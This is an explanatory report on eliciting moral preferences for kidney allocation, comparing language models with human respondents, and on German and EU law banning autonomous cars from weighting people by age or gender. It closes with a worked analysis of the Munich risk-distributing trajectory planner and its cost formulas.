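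The reasons matter for policy, however, because drawing lots suits people who think the two claims are equal, but people who flip a coin to avoid playing God might prefer a doctor to decide. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) argues for recording indecision because it helps show where a person is indifferent or torn between rules.

### Asking the same person again

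*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people give the same answers over time. Participants in two studies answered 60 questions about kidney allocation in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the questions appeared in every session, with the patients and attributes in a different order. The larger study recruited 82 people and analysed the answers of the 52 who completed at least half of the questions.

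On questions where almost everyone chose the same patient, participants gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time. On three contested questions, they did so 86% to 88% of the time. Only five of the 52 participants never changed an answer to a repeated question.

A stability of 86% is less impressive than it sounds, because the lowest possible value is 50%. If someone gives their usual answer 86% of the time, two of their answers to the same question will differ about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14).

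Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant put on each attribute, and found that participants changed their answers more often when the two patients had similar weighted totals. Haste does not seem to explain the changes. On one contested question, participants took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it.

This is awkward for survey designers, because close calls also reveal the most about a person's weights. Active learning saves time by choosing the most informative questions. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) concludes that using it requires a careful check of how variable people's answers are likely to be.

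Random wavering in people's answers has little effect on a ranking based on hundreds of respondents, like the one in the table of eight patients. It matters more for a model of one person, or when the public is almost evenly split. On one question, 52.9% of answers favoured a patient who would gain 10 years of life and had an elderly dependent over one who would gain 20 years and had no elderly dependent. Boerstler and colleagues say that such a result leaves the winner uncertain.

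People also sometimes improve their opinions by changing them. Four of the 20 people whom Keswani and colleagues interviewed changed their opinions while explaining them. One first said that a patient's ability to work should not matter, then began to treat it as a sign of quality of life. A one-time survey would have recorded only their initial opinions.

### How people reason and what simple models assume

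A model with a fixed weight for each attribute assumes that a given change always counts the same. Half of the interviewees did not weigh attributes this way. Some cared a lot about whether a patient had dependents but not about how many, whereas a fixed weight per dependent counts the second as much as the first. Others counted time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years, because they had heard that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. Two thought that child dependents mattered only if the children, or the patient, were young.

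Keswani and colleagues conclude that such models don't capture how people make moral decisions. Twenty interviews can show that these ways of reasoning exist, but not how common they are. People may also explain a choice with reasons they thought of afterwards.

A model can still predict answers without reproducing the reasoning. In the larger study by Boerstler and colleagues, models that combined many decision trees matched 89% of each participant's answers on average. But models trained on the same person's answers from different sessions agreed on only 80% of all possible pairs of patients. For simulated respondents who followed a fixed rule perfectly, agreement was still only 89%. So more than half of the disagreement would have appeared even if people had been perfectly consistent, because one session contains too few answers.

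Freedman and colleagues avoided the problem of fixed weights by estimating a separate score for each of their eight patients. They also tried a simpler model, in which each drawback multiplies a patient's score by a fixed factor. The published scores for this model seem to be matched to the wrong patients. Cancer alone is listed at 0.132 and heavy drinking alone at 0.291, so a patient with both should score 0.038, but the listed score is 0.089. If the scores are rearranged to make the multiplication work, they can produce the same ranking as the separate scores. Fixed weights therefore appear to be good enough for eight very simple patient profiles.

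A real exchange would need more than two ages and two levels of drinking. Ten ages, five levels of drinking and five diagnoses would make 250 kinds of patient and 31,125 pairs. No respondent could judge them all, so the designers would have to go back to a model that predicts the missing judgements, using the assumptions that the interviewees contradicted.

### Language models as a substitute

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models released in 2024 and 2025 the questions from these surveys. Of the eight patients, the models agreed with people on the top two and the bottom two. For the patients in between, many models prioritised light drinking over youth, while people did the reverse. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, regardless of the other attributes.

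The language models' answers also varied much less than people's. On 14 questions, 17% of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% of each model's answers. This is partly because each model was asked 60 times, while the human answers came from many different people. One person asked 60 times would also be fairly consistent. But a hospital relying on one model would get that model's view for every patient, with little sign that the public disagrees. The models rarely chose to flip a coin, even when the researchers reworded the option as "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information".

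Dickerson and colleagues took the 40 decisions made by each of 132 people in the study by McElfresh and colleagues, trained four smaller language models on the first 30, and tested them on the last ten. Training raised the best model's accuracy from 58% to 77%. A decision tree, a much simpler program that sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, reached 78% on the same data. The language models' input did not identify the person answering, so they could not predict that two people would disagree about the same pair.

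When the data included coin flips, the best language model reached 66% and the decision tree 64%. The trained language models began to flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips came where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. An exchange therefore could not rely on these models to identify the cases where the public would flip a coin.

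## German and European law: no weighing of persons by personal characteristics

The kidney researchers let age count because the public wanted it to, but German law forbids designers of driverless cars to do the same. If such a car has to endanger one of two people, its software may not favour a child over an old man because of their ages. A government commission proposed this ban in 2017, the German parliament enacted it in 2021, and the European Commission adopted a similar one for the European Union in 2022. A committee's moral judgement thus became binding law, although it conflicts with what most Moral Machine visitors chose.

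### The Ethics Commission of 2017

In 2016 the German transport minister, Alexander Dobrindt, appointed a 14-member commission to write ethical guidelines for automated driving. His ministry, the BMVI, published the commission's report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving*, in 2017. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired the commission. The other members included professors of law and philosophy, a Catholic bishop, a former federal prosecutor, the heads of Germany's automobile club and consumer federation, and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. The commission had 13 men and one woman, and was no more representative than the Moral Machine's visitors. Its members worked by discussion, and also held a hearing with outside experts and took some test drives.

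Dobrindt and Di Fabio presented the report on 20 June 2017, as acatech announced in *BMVI Ethics Commission publishes automated driving guidelines* (2017). Two months later the government adopted an action plan to implement it, according to *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving* (2017) by the law firm Bird & Bird.

Three of the commission's 20 rules deal with harm that a car can no longer prevent. Rule 7 puts human life first, so a car must, as far as the technology allows, accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to a person. The commission knew that this could go wrong, because property damage can cause an oil spill or black out a city. It adopted the rule anyway because the rule should reduce harm in most cases and engineers can implement it.

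In rule 8 the commission argues that nobody can standardise a genuine dilemma, such as a choice between one human life and another, because too much depends on the situation. A human driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, but a court judging the case afterwards may find that the driver was not to blame. Such a verdict is hard to turn into a program. Panic may excuse a driver, but programmers make their choices long before the crash and would need a justification.

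In Rule 9, the commission "strictly prohibited" any distinction in unavoidable accidents by personal features such as age, gender and physical or mental constitution. It also prohibited offsetting victims against one another, though it accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The commission said that people who create the risk by travelling must not sacrifice uninvolved people.

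Rules 8 and 9 are compatible, even though a ban is itself a standard, because the ban only excludes certain factors from the decision and leaves the choice of path open.

### The judgment on hijacked aircraft

The commission relied on a 2006 judgment in which the Federal Constitutional Court struck down part of Germany's Aviation Security Act. That part allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked passenger plane if the hijackers meant to use it to kill people on the ground. Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, protects human dignity, which the court understands to mean that the state may not treat a person as a mere object. The BMVI report summarizes the judgment as saying that the state may not sacrifice innocent people for other potential victims, because this would turn them into instruments. This applied even though the passengers would probably have died minutes later anyway.

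The commission acknowledges that both lawyers and ethicists dispute this position, but says that lawmakers should follow it.

A ban on considering age does not follow directly from the judgment, which concerned numbers of people, perhaps 100 passengers against thousands in a stadium. A car that must hit either a child or an old man will sacrifice somebody whatever it does, so the ban also requires the idea that all lives have equal worth. German legal thinking treats this idea, too, as part of dignity. The lawyer von Ungern-Sternberg (2019), in *Tod durch Algorithmus?* ("Death by Algorithm?"), connects the two ideas and notes that if algorithms were allowed to decide about life and death, people could see this as approval of the unequal value of human lives.

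### From the report to two laws

By 2021 the German government wanted to move driverless vehicles from trials into regular operation, at first in defined areas. This was the purpose of the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, its bill to amend the Road Traffic Act. Parliament passed the amendment that year, and the rule is now in section 1e of the act, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909). Under this section, a driverless car needs an accident-avoidance system that

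- aims to avoid and reduce harm,
- takes account of the importance of different legal interests, with human life first, if it cannot avoid harming one or another of them, and
- provides for no further weighting by personal characteristics if it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which contains the technical requirements for approving driverless vehicles, brought the ban into EU law.

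| | Ethics Commission, 2017 | Road Traffic Act, 2021 | EU regulation, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Advice to the government | Binding in Germany | Binding in all member states |
| Personal characteristics | No distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution | No "further" weighting by personal characteristics | No weighting by personal characteristics |
| When the ban applies | Any unavoidable accident | Unavoidable danger to one human life or another | Unavoidable risk to one human life or another |
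| People and property | Accept damage to animals and property to prevent injury | Human life has the highest priority | Human life has the highest priority |
| Number of victims | No offsetting, but programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| People inside and outside the car | Those who create the risk must not sacrifice those who are not involved | No specific rule | Protecting people outside must not rank below protecting people inside |

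The two laws leave out the commission's list of examples, so engineers have to work out whether a wheelchair or a police uniform is a personal characteristic. The laws are also narrower than rule 9, because their literal wording covers only cases where lives are in danger. If a car cannot avoid breaking either a child's leg or an old man's, and no one's life is at risk, rule 9 applies but the laws, read literally, do not. A court might still extend the ban to such a case, because equal treatment is also a constitutional principle.

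The last row of the table concerns the car that Bonnefon and colleagues' respondents preferred to buy, which protects its passenger whatever the harm to others. The EU regulation prohibits such a car, but it does not require a passenger to die for others, because a car can comply by giving everyone's life the same weight.

The Ethics Commission was less clear. It described a car on a hillside road that must either drive over a cliff with its driver or head toward several children. The commission opposed requiring the driver to sacrifice himself, but it also said that people who create the risks of travel must not sacrifice uninvolved people. If the children count as uninvolved, the car seems unable to respect both principles.

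Both laws cover few vehicles. Section 1e applies to driverless cars in an approved area. It does not apply to the more common automated systems that hand control back to a driver. The EU regulation covers driverless vehicles in set areas or on fixed routes, and automated parking. The small-series scheme limits registrations to 1,500 vehicles of each type per year in the EU. Section 1e now accepts an EU approval instead of a German one, so some cars in Germany may operate under the European wording.

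### Changes in 2026

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), an amendment that prepares for approving cars with automated valet parking in unlimited numbers, left the ban on weighing people by personal characteristics unchanged. Such cars may drive no faster than 30 km/h while parking themselves and must avoid every collision with people or obstacles in their path, so engineers have little reason to rank victims. Germany last amended its Road Traffic Act in May 2026, and the act still contains the ban.

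In June 2026 a United Nations forum for vehicle standards approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, as UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The forum approved two texts because countries that approve vehicles before sale and countries that let manufacturers certify them belong to different agreements. The United Nations (2026) received the draft regulation for the first group on 28 July 2026. The draft will count as adopted unless enough countries object within six months, so the earliest adoption date is the end of January 2027.

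The law firm Sidley quotes a draft of the other text, which requires a car that cannot avoid a collision to "aim to mitigate its severity". The draft contains no numerical performance requirements, so somebody still has to decide how to measure severity. A measure that depends on how frail the victim is can clash with the European ban.

### The conflict with the surveys

Moral Machine visitors spared the younger group in about three out of four age dilemmas, and a car that followed this preference would be illegal in Germany. But Rule 7 matches the visitors' strongest preference, which was to spare humans over pets. Bigman and Gray found that most people want equal treatment on gender, fitness and social status when a survey offers that option. Only age remains seriously disputed, and the evidence on it is mixed.

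The main argument for overriding the preference for the young concerns the role of the state. A survey respondent who saves a child expresses an opinion, but a state that wrote the same preference into law would be telling every old person that it protects them less. Constitutional rights exist partly so that majorities cannot vote them away. Even if old people also tend to favour the young, as the Moral Machine data suggest, those who do cannot give up the rights of those who don't.

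The best argument against the ban is that a rule favouring the young would benefit everyone who lives their whole life under it, because people are young before they are old. Suppose everyone has a one-in-a-million chance at age 10, and again at age 70, of being in a crash in which a car must kill either a 10-year-old or a 70-year-old. The child would lose 70 years of life and the older person 15. If the car chooses at random, each person can expect to lose 42.5 millionths of a year over a lifetime (half of 70 plus half of 15). If it always spares the child, each person can expect to lose 15 millionths. These figures leave aside people who die before they reach 70. The same argument does not work for gender or social status, since most people remain the same gender all their lives.

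One reply is that people who are already old when the rule begins would be disadvantaged by it without having benefited from it earlier, though this problem would shrink with every generation. A better reply is that the law does not measure the wrong of a killing by the years of life lost. Murdering an 80-year-old is as serious a crime as murdering a 20-year-old, and few people want to change that.

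Awad and colleagues warn that policymakers who give children no special status will have trouble explaining this, especially after a car kills a child in such a situation. Their warning is a good reason to explain the ban beforehand but only weakly supports dropping it.

On balance, the ban seems right for cars, even though the argument from a whole lifetime has force. Crashes that force a choice between a child and an old man are so rare that a rule favouring the young would save few years of life. Every car would also need software to estimate people's ages and rank people by age, and that software would sometimes mistake a short adult for a child.

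### Choosing by number of people

Respondents still preferred saving more people even when they could choose equal treatment. Yet the Ethics Commission could not agree on this preference, and neither law mentions it.

The commission's report makes a case for programming cars to minimise the number of victims. Programmers write the software before anyone knows who will be in a crash. If the software lowers everyone's risk equally, it is in everyone's interest, including that of the people it later sacrifices. The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance but makes everybody safer.

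In an invented example, a car must hit either three people walking together or a fourth walking alone. Beforehand, each of the four is equally likely to be the one alone, so each person's risk of being hit is 75% if the car hits the group, 50% if it chooses at random, and 25% if it hits the person walking alone. All four would have chosen beforehand to protect the group.

But some people know which position they will be in. A night nurse who always walks home alone is never part of the group. For her, a random choice in such a crash means a 50% risk, while protecting the group means a 100% risk. Protecting the group therefore fails the commission's condition, taken literally, that the programming must reduce everyone's risk "in equal measure".

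The argument would also have supported the Aviation Security Act. Parliament passed that act before anyone knew who would be on a hijacked plane, and most people could have expected it to make them safer, but the court still rejected it. The commission replies that programmers decide before the victims' identity is known, whereas a minister would have decided about a particular plane. This is a real difference in who decides and when, but the pedestrian still dies so that others can live.

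The commission therefore refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It saw a possible exception when several people are already in immediate danger and the only question is how many of them to save. If a car is about to hit a mother and her child and can still avoid one of them, saving one wrongs nobody. If it can save both only by swerving onto the pavement and killing a man who was safe there, the case is much closer to the one in the aircraft judgment. The commission did not agree on these cases and recommended further study.

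A car that considers how many people it would harm probably complies with the wording of section 1e and the EU regulation. The number of people in a group is not a personal characteristic, and the duty to reduce harm supports harming fewer people. A manufacturer whose cars swerve into safe bystanders to save larger groups would still take a constitutional risk in Germany.

### A school and a helmet

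Slowing down near a school is easy to defend because the car responds to a place, and the ban applies only when danger to one life or another is unavoidable. Germany's road traffic regulations require drivers to take special care around children, elderly people and people who need help, by reducing speed and being ready to brake. Section 1e obliges a driverless car to follow the traffic rules that apply to drivers. So the car may have to recognise a child in order to slow down, but it must not favour the child in a dilemma.

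The boundary between dilemmas and everyday driving is not sharp. A car driving between schoolchildren on the right and pensioners on the left might move half a metre to the left, making the children slightly safer and the pensioners slightly less safe. This is not a dilemma in the ordinary sense, but the EU regulation refers to an unavoidable alternative "risk" to life, and some risk on both sides is unavoidable unless the car stops. If the ban covered such small risks, it would extend well beyond crashes to much of everyday driving. Engineers have designed a planner that tries to spread this everyday risk fairly.

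A cyclist with a helmet beside one without is a harder case. Engineers can write the expected number of deaths on a path as

expected deaths = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

where p is each person's chance of dying and w is the weight of that person's life. The ban clearly requires the same w for everybody. It is less clear whether p may depend on who the person is.

Suppose the same impact would kill 40% of cyclists without helmets and 20% of cyclists with them. Over 100 crashes in which a car must hit one or the other, always hitting the cyclist with the helmet would kill 20 people, while choosing at random would kill 30. A car programmed to minimise deaths would therefore hit the cyclist who had protected herself. Such crashes are too rare to give cyclists much reason to leave their helmets at home. But a cyclist who bought a helmet for protection can fairly object if a car hits her because she is wearing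 it.

A helmet is equipment, so it may not be a personal characteristic, but age is one and raises the same problem. If an impact would kill an 80-year-old 30% of the time and a 30-year-old 10% of the time, a car that uses these figures to minimise the risk of death will hit the 30-year-old. It gives both lives equal weight, yet their ages determine which person it hits. It also spares the older person, whereas Moral Machine visitors preferred to spare the young.

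Rule 9 counts against using such figures, because it prohibits any distinction by physical constitution. Another provision in the European Commission's regulation supports using them, since it states that a car's strategy for avoiding or softening a collision "should" take account of the vulnerability of road users. The two are easiest to reconcile if vulnerability refers to types of road user, and the regulation itself uses "vulnerable road users" for pedestrians and cyclists. A car could then consider that a cyclist has less protection than a person in a lorry, without comparing two cyclists by age or by whether they wear helmets. Some people would die whom more exact predictions would have saved, but the car would not need to examine anyone's body, and careful people would not become targets.

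### What an engineer must do

A ban on using an attribute is much easier to write into a specification than a duty to rank outcomes. A car that must ignore age needs no definition of "child", no sensor that can identify one and no weights for different ages. nuTonomy's kinetic-energy rule already complies with such a ban.

In a system made of separate parts, the simplest method is to keep personal characteristics out of the emergency planner. The perception software may recognise a child so that the car slows down, but in an emergency it passes on only each person's position, speed and type of road user. Engineers can then check that age appears in neither the planner's inputs nor its cost function.

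This works less well in a single large model trained on examples of driving. Human drivers may give children more room or brake harder for them, and the model will imitate the driving in its training data. Deleting every record of age does not prevent this, because camera images still show height, gait and schoolbags, and maps still show where the schools are. A model that learns to steer away from people under 1.4 metres tall will favour most children, even if it has no concept of a child.

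Neither law makes clear whether this is illegal. Under both, a system may not "provide for" weighting by personal characteristics, which sounds like something a designer puts in on purpose. On that interpretation, a tendency that a model learned by itself would be allowed, although it does the same harm to the old man the car hits. It makes more sense to treat whatever the system reliably does as part of its design. Otherwise manufacturers could avoid the ban by training a model and not checking closely what it had learned.

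A ban on weighting does not guarantee equal safety, because unequal treatment can also come from poor detection. If the software detects short people later than tall ones, the car will brake later for children. Few people would call that weighting, but it does more harm to children than a forbidden term in a cost function that the car almost never uses.

### What an inspector could check

Much of the evidence comes from the manufacturer. In Germany, the manufacturer must make a binding declaration to the Federal Motor Transport Authority that the car meets the requirements of section 1e. For EU approval, the manufacturer submits a description of the system, an outline of the software architecture, its test scenarios and results, and a declaration that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks. An inspector can check whether a hand-written cost function in such a file uses age, but a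 trained model may have no specific line of code that shows this.

Crash data can show what a driverless car did but may not show why. Germany's Road Traffic Act requires the car's keeper to store 13 kinds of data, including its position, speed and acceleration. The car must record them in accidents and near-accidents, and when it swerves unexpectedly. The list does not include the other paths the software considered or what it had concluded about the people in front of the car. The EU regulation also requires a record of the software version, which at least lets investigators rerun the same software in simulation.

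A better method would be to test pairs of emergencies that differ in one characteristic. The inspector simulates the same emergency thousands of times, with a man in the car's path in half of the runs and a woman of the same height and speed in the other half, and counts how often the car swerves for each. Detecting a small difference takes many runs. If the car swerves for the woman in 53% of runs and for the man in 50%, the inspector needs about 2,200 runs of each for the difference to be twice its standard error.

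The pairs are harder to build for age, because a child is shorter than an adult, moves differently and is harder to see behind a parked car. If the car treats the two differently, it may be giving their lives different weights, or it may be correctly predicting that the child is about to run. In a modular system, an inspector could change the label "child" to "adult" and leave everything else alone, but a single trained model may have no such label.

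This kind of judgement will still be needed under the new UN regulations. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the regulations rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its written argument that the car is safe, and monitoring after sale than on strict pass-or-fail tests. An inspector who wants to know whether a car favours the young will have to ask for the paired tests, because a declaration that the system ignores age is only as reliable as the manufacturer's own search for indirect effects.

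## A trajectory planner that distributes risk

German and European law forbid a driverless car to weigh people by age or gender, but they give little guidance on how much a car may endanger a cyclist to keep its passenger safe. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) have addressed this question with a formula in their trajectory planner, a program that plans a car's motion. The planner estimates the risk each possible path poses to every nearby road user, and the formula turns those risks into a penalty score for the path.

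### What a car can detect

In the Moral Machine's dilemmas, it was certain that a car would kill a doctor or a homeless person, but a real car has only estimates. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, describes a car that estimates a 90% chance that there is a pedestrian on the pavement ahead, a 70% chance that she will run into the road, and a 98% chance that no vehicle is in its blind spot. If these estimates are independent, there is a 63% chance that somebody runs out and a 2% chance that a lane change meets an unseen vehicle. Whether the car should change lanes also depends on how bad each collision would be.

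The severity of harm is uncertain too. Goodall cites research in which a drunk person was twice as likely to die in a crash as a sober one, and a 70-year-old three times as likely as a 20-year-old. A car cannot measure drunkenness or age. *Autonomous Driving Ethics* (Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues, 2021) adds that it does not know how many people are in another vehicle, where they sit or whether they are wearing seat belts. It can estimate the type of road user, the rough mass, the difference in speed and the angle of impact. It cannot predict from these whether somebody will die or be seriously injured, and it is even less able to determine social status.

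### Can engineers design dilemmas out?

Some writers conclude that a car never needs a rule for dilemmas. Davnall argues in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* that braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving, given how tyres grip and how little the car knows. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* reports a survey in which participants wanted the car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop by default, whether or not this did the most good.

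Braking in a straight line is a sensible default, but it isn't always the best choice. Geisslinger and colleagues point out that the argument for always doing it depends on the obstacles being equally far away. If a pedestrian is 10 metres ahead and a parked van is 20 metres ahead in the next lane, swerving gives the car twice the distance to slow down.

*The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel, 2024) summarises another objection, from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. A car with enough control to choose whom to hit can probably avoid the crash altogether. This makes dilemmas unlikely but possible, since brakes can fail while the steering works.

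Even rare dilemmas could occur many times a year. Freewheeling's *Why Doesn’t the AV Industry Care About the “Trolley Problem”?* cites a calculation by Samuel Schwartz, based on an estimate that people drive 12 trillion miles a year worldwide. If a dilemma occurred once in 12 billion miles, there would still be 1,000 a year. The rate is assumed, so the calculation shows only that "very rare" does not mean "never".

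### Every lane position shifts risk

The better reply is that a car distributes danger even when nothing goes wrong. Himmelreich thinks the hard questions come from ordinary traffic, and calls extreme situations "a distraction". Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan made a similar point in 2019 with the example of a car driving between a cyclist and a truck. If the car moves away from the truck, its passenger is safer but the cyclist is in more danger.

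In an invented example, a company's cars drive through such a gap a billion times a year. A crash with the cyclist seriously injures the cyclist 60% of the time, and a crash with the truck seriously injures the car's passenger 20% of the time.

| Per billion passes | Middle of the gap | 20 cm closer to the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes with a cyclist | 30 | 20 |
| Crashes with a truck | 20 | 35 |
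| All crashes | 50 | 55 |
| Cyclists seriously injured | 18 | 12 |
| Passengers seriously injured | 4 | 7 |

No car faced a dilemma in any of these passes, but whoever chose the lane position decided whether six more cyclists or three more passengers would be seriously injured. Avoiding crashes is also not enough as a goal, because in this example the position with fewer crashes has more injuries.

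Companies have considered such choices for years. Goodall describes a 2014 Google patent in which a car between a large truck and a small car moves toward the small car, presumably because hitting it would do less damage overall. Over millions of miles, people in small cars would have slightly more crashes and truck drivers slightly fewer, without either group being asked. Goodall worries about a similar effect when a car stays farther from heavy vehicles than from light ones. If poorer people tend to own small, cheap cars, they will be in more of the crashes.

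Another Google patent describes a method that multiplies the probability of each bad event by a number for how bad it is. In its example table, hitting a pedestrian has a badness of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001%, so its penalty is 1. Losing the camera's current view has a badness of 10 and a probability of 10%, so its penalty is also 1. Goodall cautions that the figures are only illustrations, but any planner of this kind needs numbers that weigh a pedestrian's safety against everything else.

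Regulators have stepped in before when a design moved risk onto other people. The European Union banned bull bars, the metal frames on the front of some cars, because they made crashes worse for pedestrians. Koopman and Widen want a similar restriction on self-driving cars, which would have to limit how much risk they transfer to vulnerable groups as well as lower total risk compared with human drivers. However, a preference for driving 20 centimetres further to the right is harder for an inspector to detect than a bull bar.

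### How the Munich planner estimates risk

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) turned the 2021 framework into working software. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the final version in 2023. At each moment, the planner estimates the risk to each road user on each candidate path and sorts the paths into four levels of validity. From the highest level available, it then chooses the path with the lowest value of its cost function.

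Risk here means

R = p × H

where p is the probability of a collision and H is the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. To find p, a neural network predicts where each road user will go. It gives a most likely route with a bell-shaped spread of other positions around it, and p depends on how much of that spread overlaps with the car's planned position.

Harm depends mainly on how abruptly the crash changes a person's speed. For road user A in a collision with B, this change is

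Δv = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. Suppose a 1,500 kg car at 50 km/h runs into the back of a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle and is riding at 15 km/h. The difference in speed is 35 km/h. The cyclist's speed changes by 1,500/1,590 of that, or 33 km/h, and the car's by only 2 km/h.

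A second formula turns this change into harm:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

H rises from near 0 for a gentle bump toward 1 for a violent crash. The researchers calibrated it to the probability of an injury that doctors class as serious or worse. They fitted the constants to an American crash database, separately for people inside vehicles and for unprotected people such as cyclists. The term c_area depends on which part of the vehicle is hit. They left out age and gender, as the legal ban requires.

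The estimate is crude. It counts a serious injury that heals the same as a death, because the researchers did not want to rank death against lifelong disability. It includes uncertainty about where other people will go, but leaves out errors in detecting them and people hidden behind parked cars. Since p changes from moment to moment, the planner uses only the highest value of p × H along the path. This avoids counting the same possible crash many times, but it means a car that stays close beside a cyclist for ten seconds is assigned the same risk as one that is equally close for one second.

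### Four principles in one formula

The researchers combined four principles for sharing risk because they found no single one satisfactory. In the table, n is the number of road users and R₁ to Rₙ are their risks.

| Principle | Cost | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes | J_B = (R₁ + … + Rₙ) / n | Lowers the average risk |
| Equality | J_E = average gap between the risks of any two road users | Evens out the risks |
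| Maximin | J_M = (greatest harm to anyone)^γ | Makes the worst possible injury less severe, however unlikely it is |
| Responsibility | J_R = r₁R₁ + … + rₙRₙ | Gives less protection to people who cause the danger |

The combined cost is

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

The w's are the principles' weights. In normal driving, the planner adds costs for discomfort and lost time.

The 2021 framework shows how equality and maximin fail when used alone. If one path would certainly kill two people and another would give one of them a 1% chance of a scratch, a planner using only equality would choose the first, because both people would then have the same risk. Maximin ignores probability, so a planner using only maximin would choose a path that certainly injures everybody almost fatally over one that gives one person a 1% chance of dying. Adding the principles together with equal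 weights and γ set to 1 avoids both results.

Geisslinger and colleagues also applied the framework to the trolley problem, with one certain death on one path and five on the other. Equality and maximin produce a tie, so any positive weight on the Bayes principle makes the car kill the one person. The formula does not account for whether that person was safe until the car swerved. Germany's Ethics Commission could not agree on this question, which the planner settles with a weight.

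The responsibility term lowers the protection of people who break traffic rules. The planner calculates the area each road user could physically and legally reach. If a pedestrian could be in the car's path only by breaking a rule, the planner assigns the pedestrian a responsibility value r between 0 and 1 and leaves part of the risk to that pedestrian out of its cost function. It also assigns responsibility to a driver who could run into the car ahead, and a little to all motor vehicles because their mass makes them dangerous. The researchers hope this will discourage people from stepping in front of cars they expect to stop. They concede that software can't tell a careless pedestrian from one fleeing danger.

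As published, J_B and J_R can reward the car for putting the pedestrian in more danger, because J_B divides each person's risk by the number of road users, n, but J_R does not. Together, the two terms multiply a person's risk by (1/n − r), and they reward extra risk whenever this is negative. With four road users and an r of 0.5, it is 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25. The researchers say that the formula never seeks to raise a responsible person's risk without benefit to others, so they presumably meant to divide both terms by n.

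### A passenger and a cyclist

In an invented example, a car can take one of two paths. The risks are set far higher than in normal driving to keep the numbers readable.

| | Path 1 | Path 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger's risk | 2% | 5% |
| Cyclist's risk | 6% | 4% |
| Total risk | 8% | 9% |
| Risk of the worst-off person | 6% | 5% |
| Gap between the two | 4 points | 1 point |

Minimising total risk picks path 1. Protecting the worst-off person picks path 2, and so does equality. With only the Bayes and equality terms, the costs in percentage points are

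path 1: 4w_B + 4w_E

path 2: 4.5w_B + 1w_E

The car takes path 1 only if w_B is more than six times w_E. With equal weights, path 1 has a cost of 8 and path 2 has a cost of 5.5, so the car takes path 2 and the passenger bears more of the risk.

Adding the maximin term can reverse this, because the planner applies it to harm instead of risk. Suppose the cyclist's 6% risk on path 1 comes from a 10% chance of a collision with a harm of 0.6. On path 2 the car leaves more room but drives faster, so the 4% risk comes from a 5% chance of a collision with a harm of 0.8. If the passenger's harm is lower than the cyclist's on both paths, maximin picks path 1, although the worst-off person's risk is higher there.

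With all three weights equal and γ = 1, path 1 has a cost of 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.6 = 0.68 and path 2 has a cost of 0.045 + 0.01 + 0.8 = 0.855, so the car takes path 1. The maximin term almost entirely determines this result because the harms are so much larger than the risks. The exponent γ is meant to correct this, since a high power makes numbers below 1 much smaller. At γ = 20, the costs are about 0.080 and 0.067, and the car takes path 2 again. Equal weights are therefore not neutral, and someone also has to choose γ, which in this example determines the car's path.

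### A cap on risk

The planner also has a maximum acceptable risk. It may take a path above this limit only if no path stays within it. A car behind a cyclist, for example, must wait if overtaking would exceed the limit. In the example with two paths, a limit of 5% per person would rule out path 1 whatever the weights were. If the limit were 3%, both paths would exceed it, and the planner would compare the paths on risk alone, ignoring comfort and travel time.

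A risk cap of zero would prevent the car from driving at all, because all driving carries some risk. Geisslinger and colleagues leave it to society to set the cap. They suggest the safety of human drivers as a starting point, though they expect people to demand much greater safety from a machine. They also note that speed limits already cap risk implicitly.

People can understand a cap on risk and argue about it, but a cap on each manoeuvre doesn't limit the total. Suppose the cap is a one-in-a-million chance of serious injury, and a fleet overtakes ten million cyclists a day. If every manoeuvre carried the maximum risk allowed, about ten people a day would be seriously injured even though every car complied with the cap.

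### The simulated tests

The researchers tested the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios from city streets, country roads and motorways in the United States, Europe and China. They took some from recorded traffic and built others to be dangerous. They compared the planner, with equal weights, with a "selfish" version that minimised only its own car's risk and a "standard" version that ignored risk.

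Most risks were close to zero under all three planners, so the researchers looked at the 100 highest values for each group of road users. Taking risk into account lowered it for everybody. The ethical planner's own car faced about the same risk as the selfish planner's, while other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, faced much less. If that holds up, a planner can protect cyclists with very little added risk to passengers.

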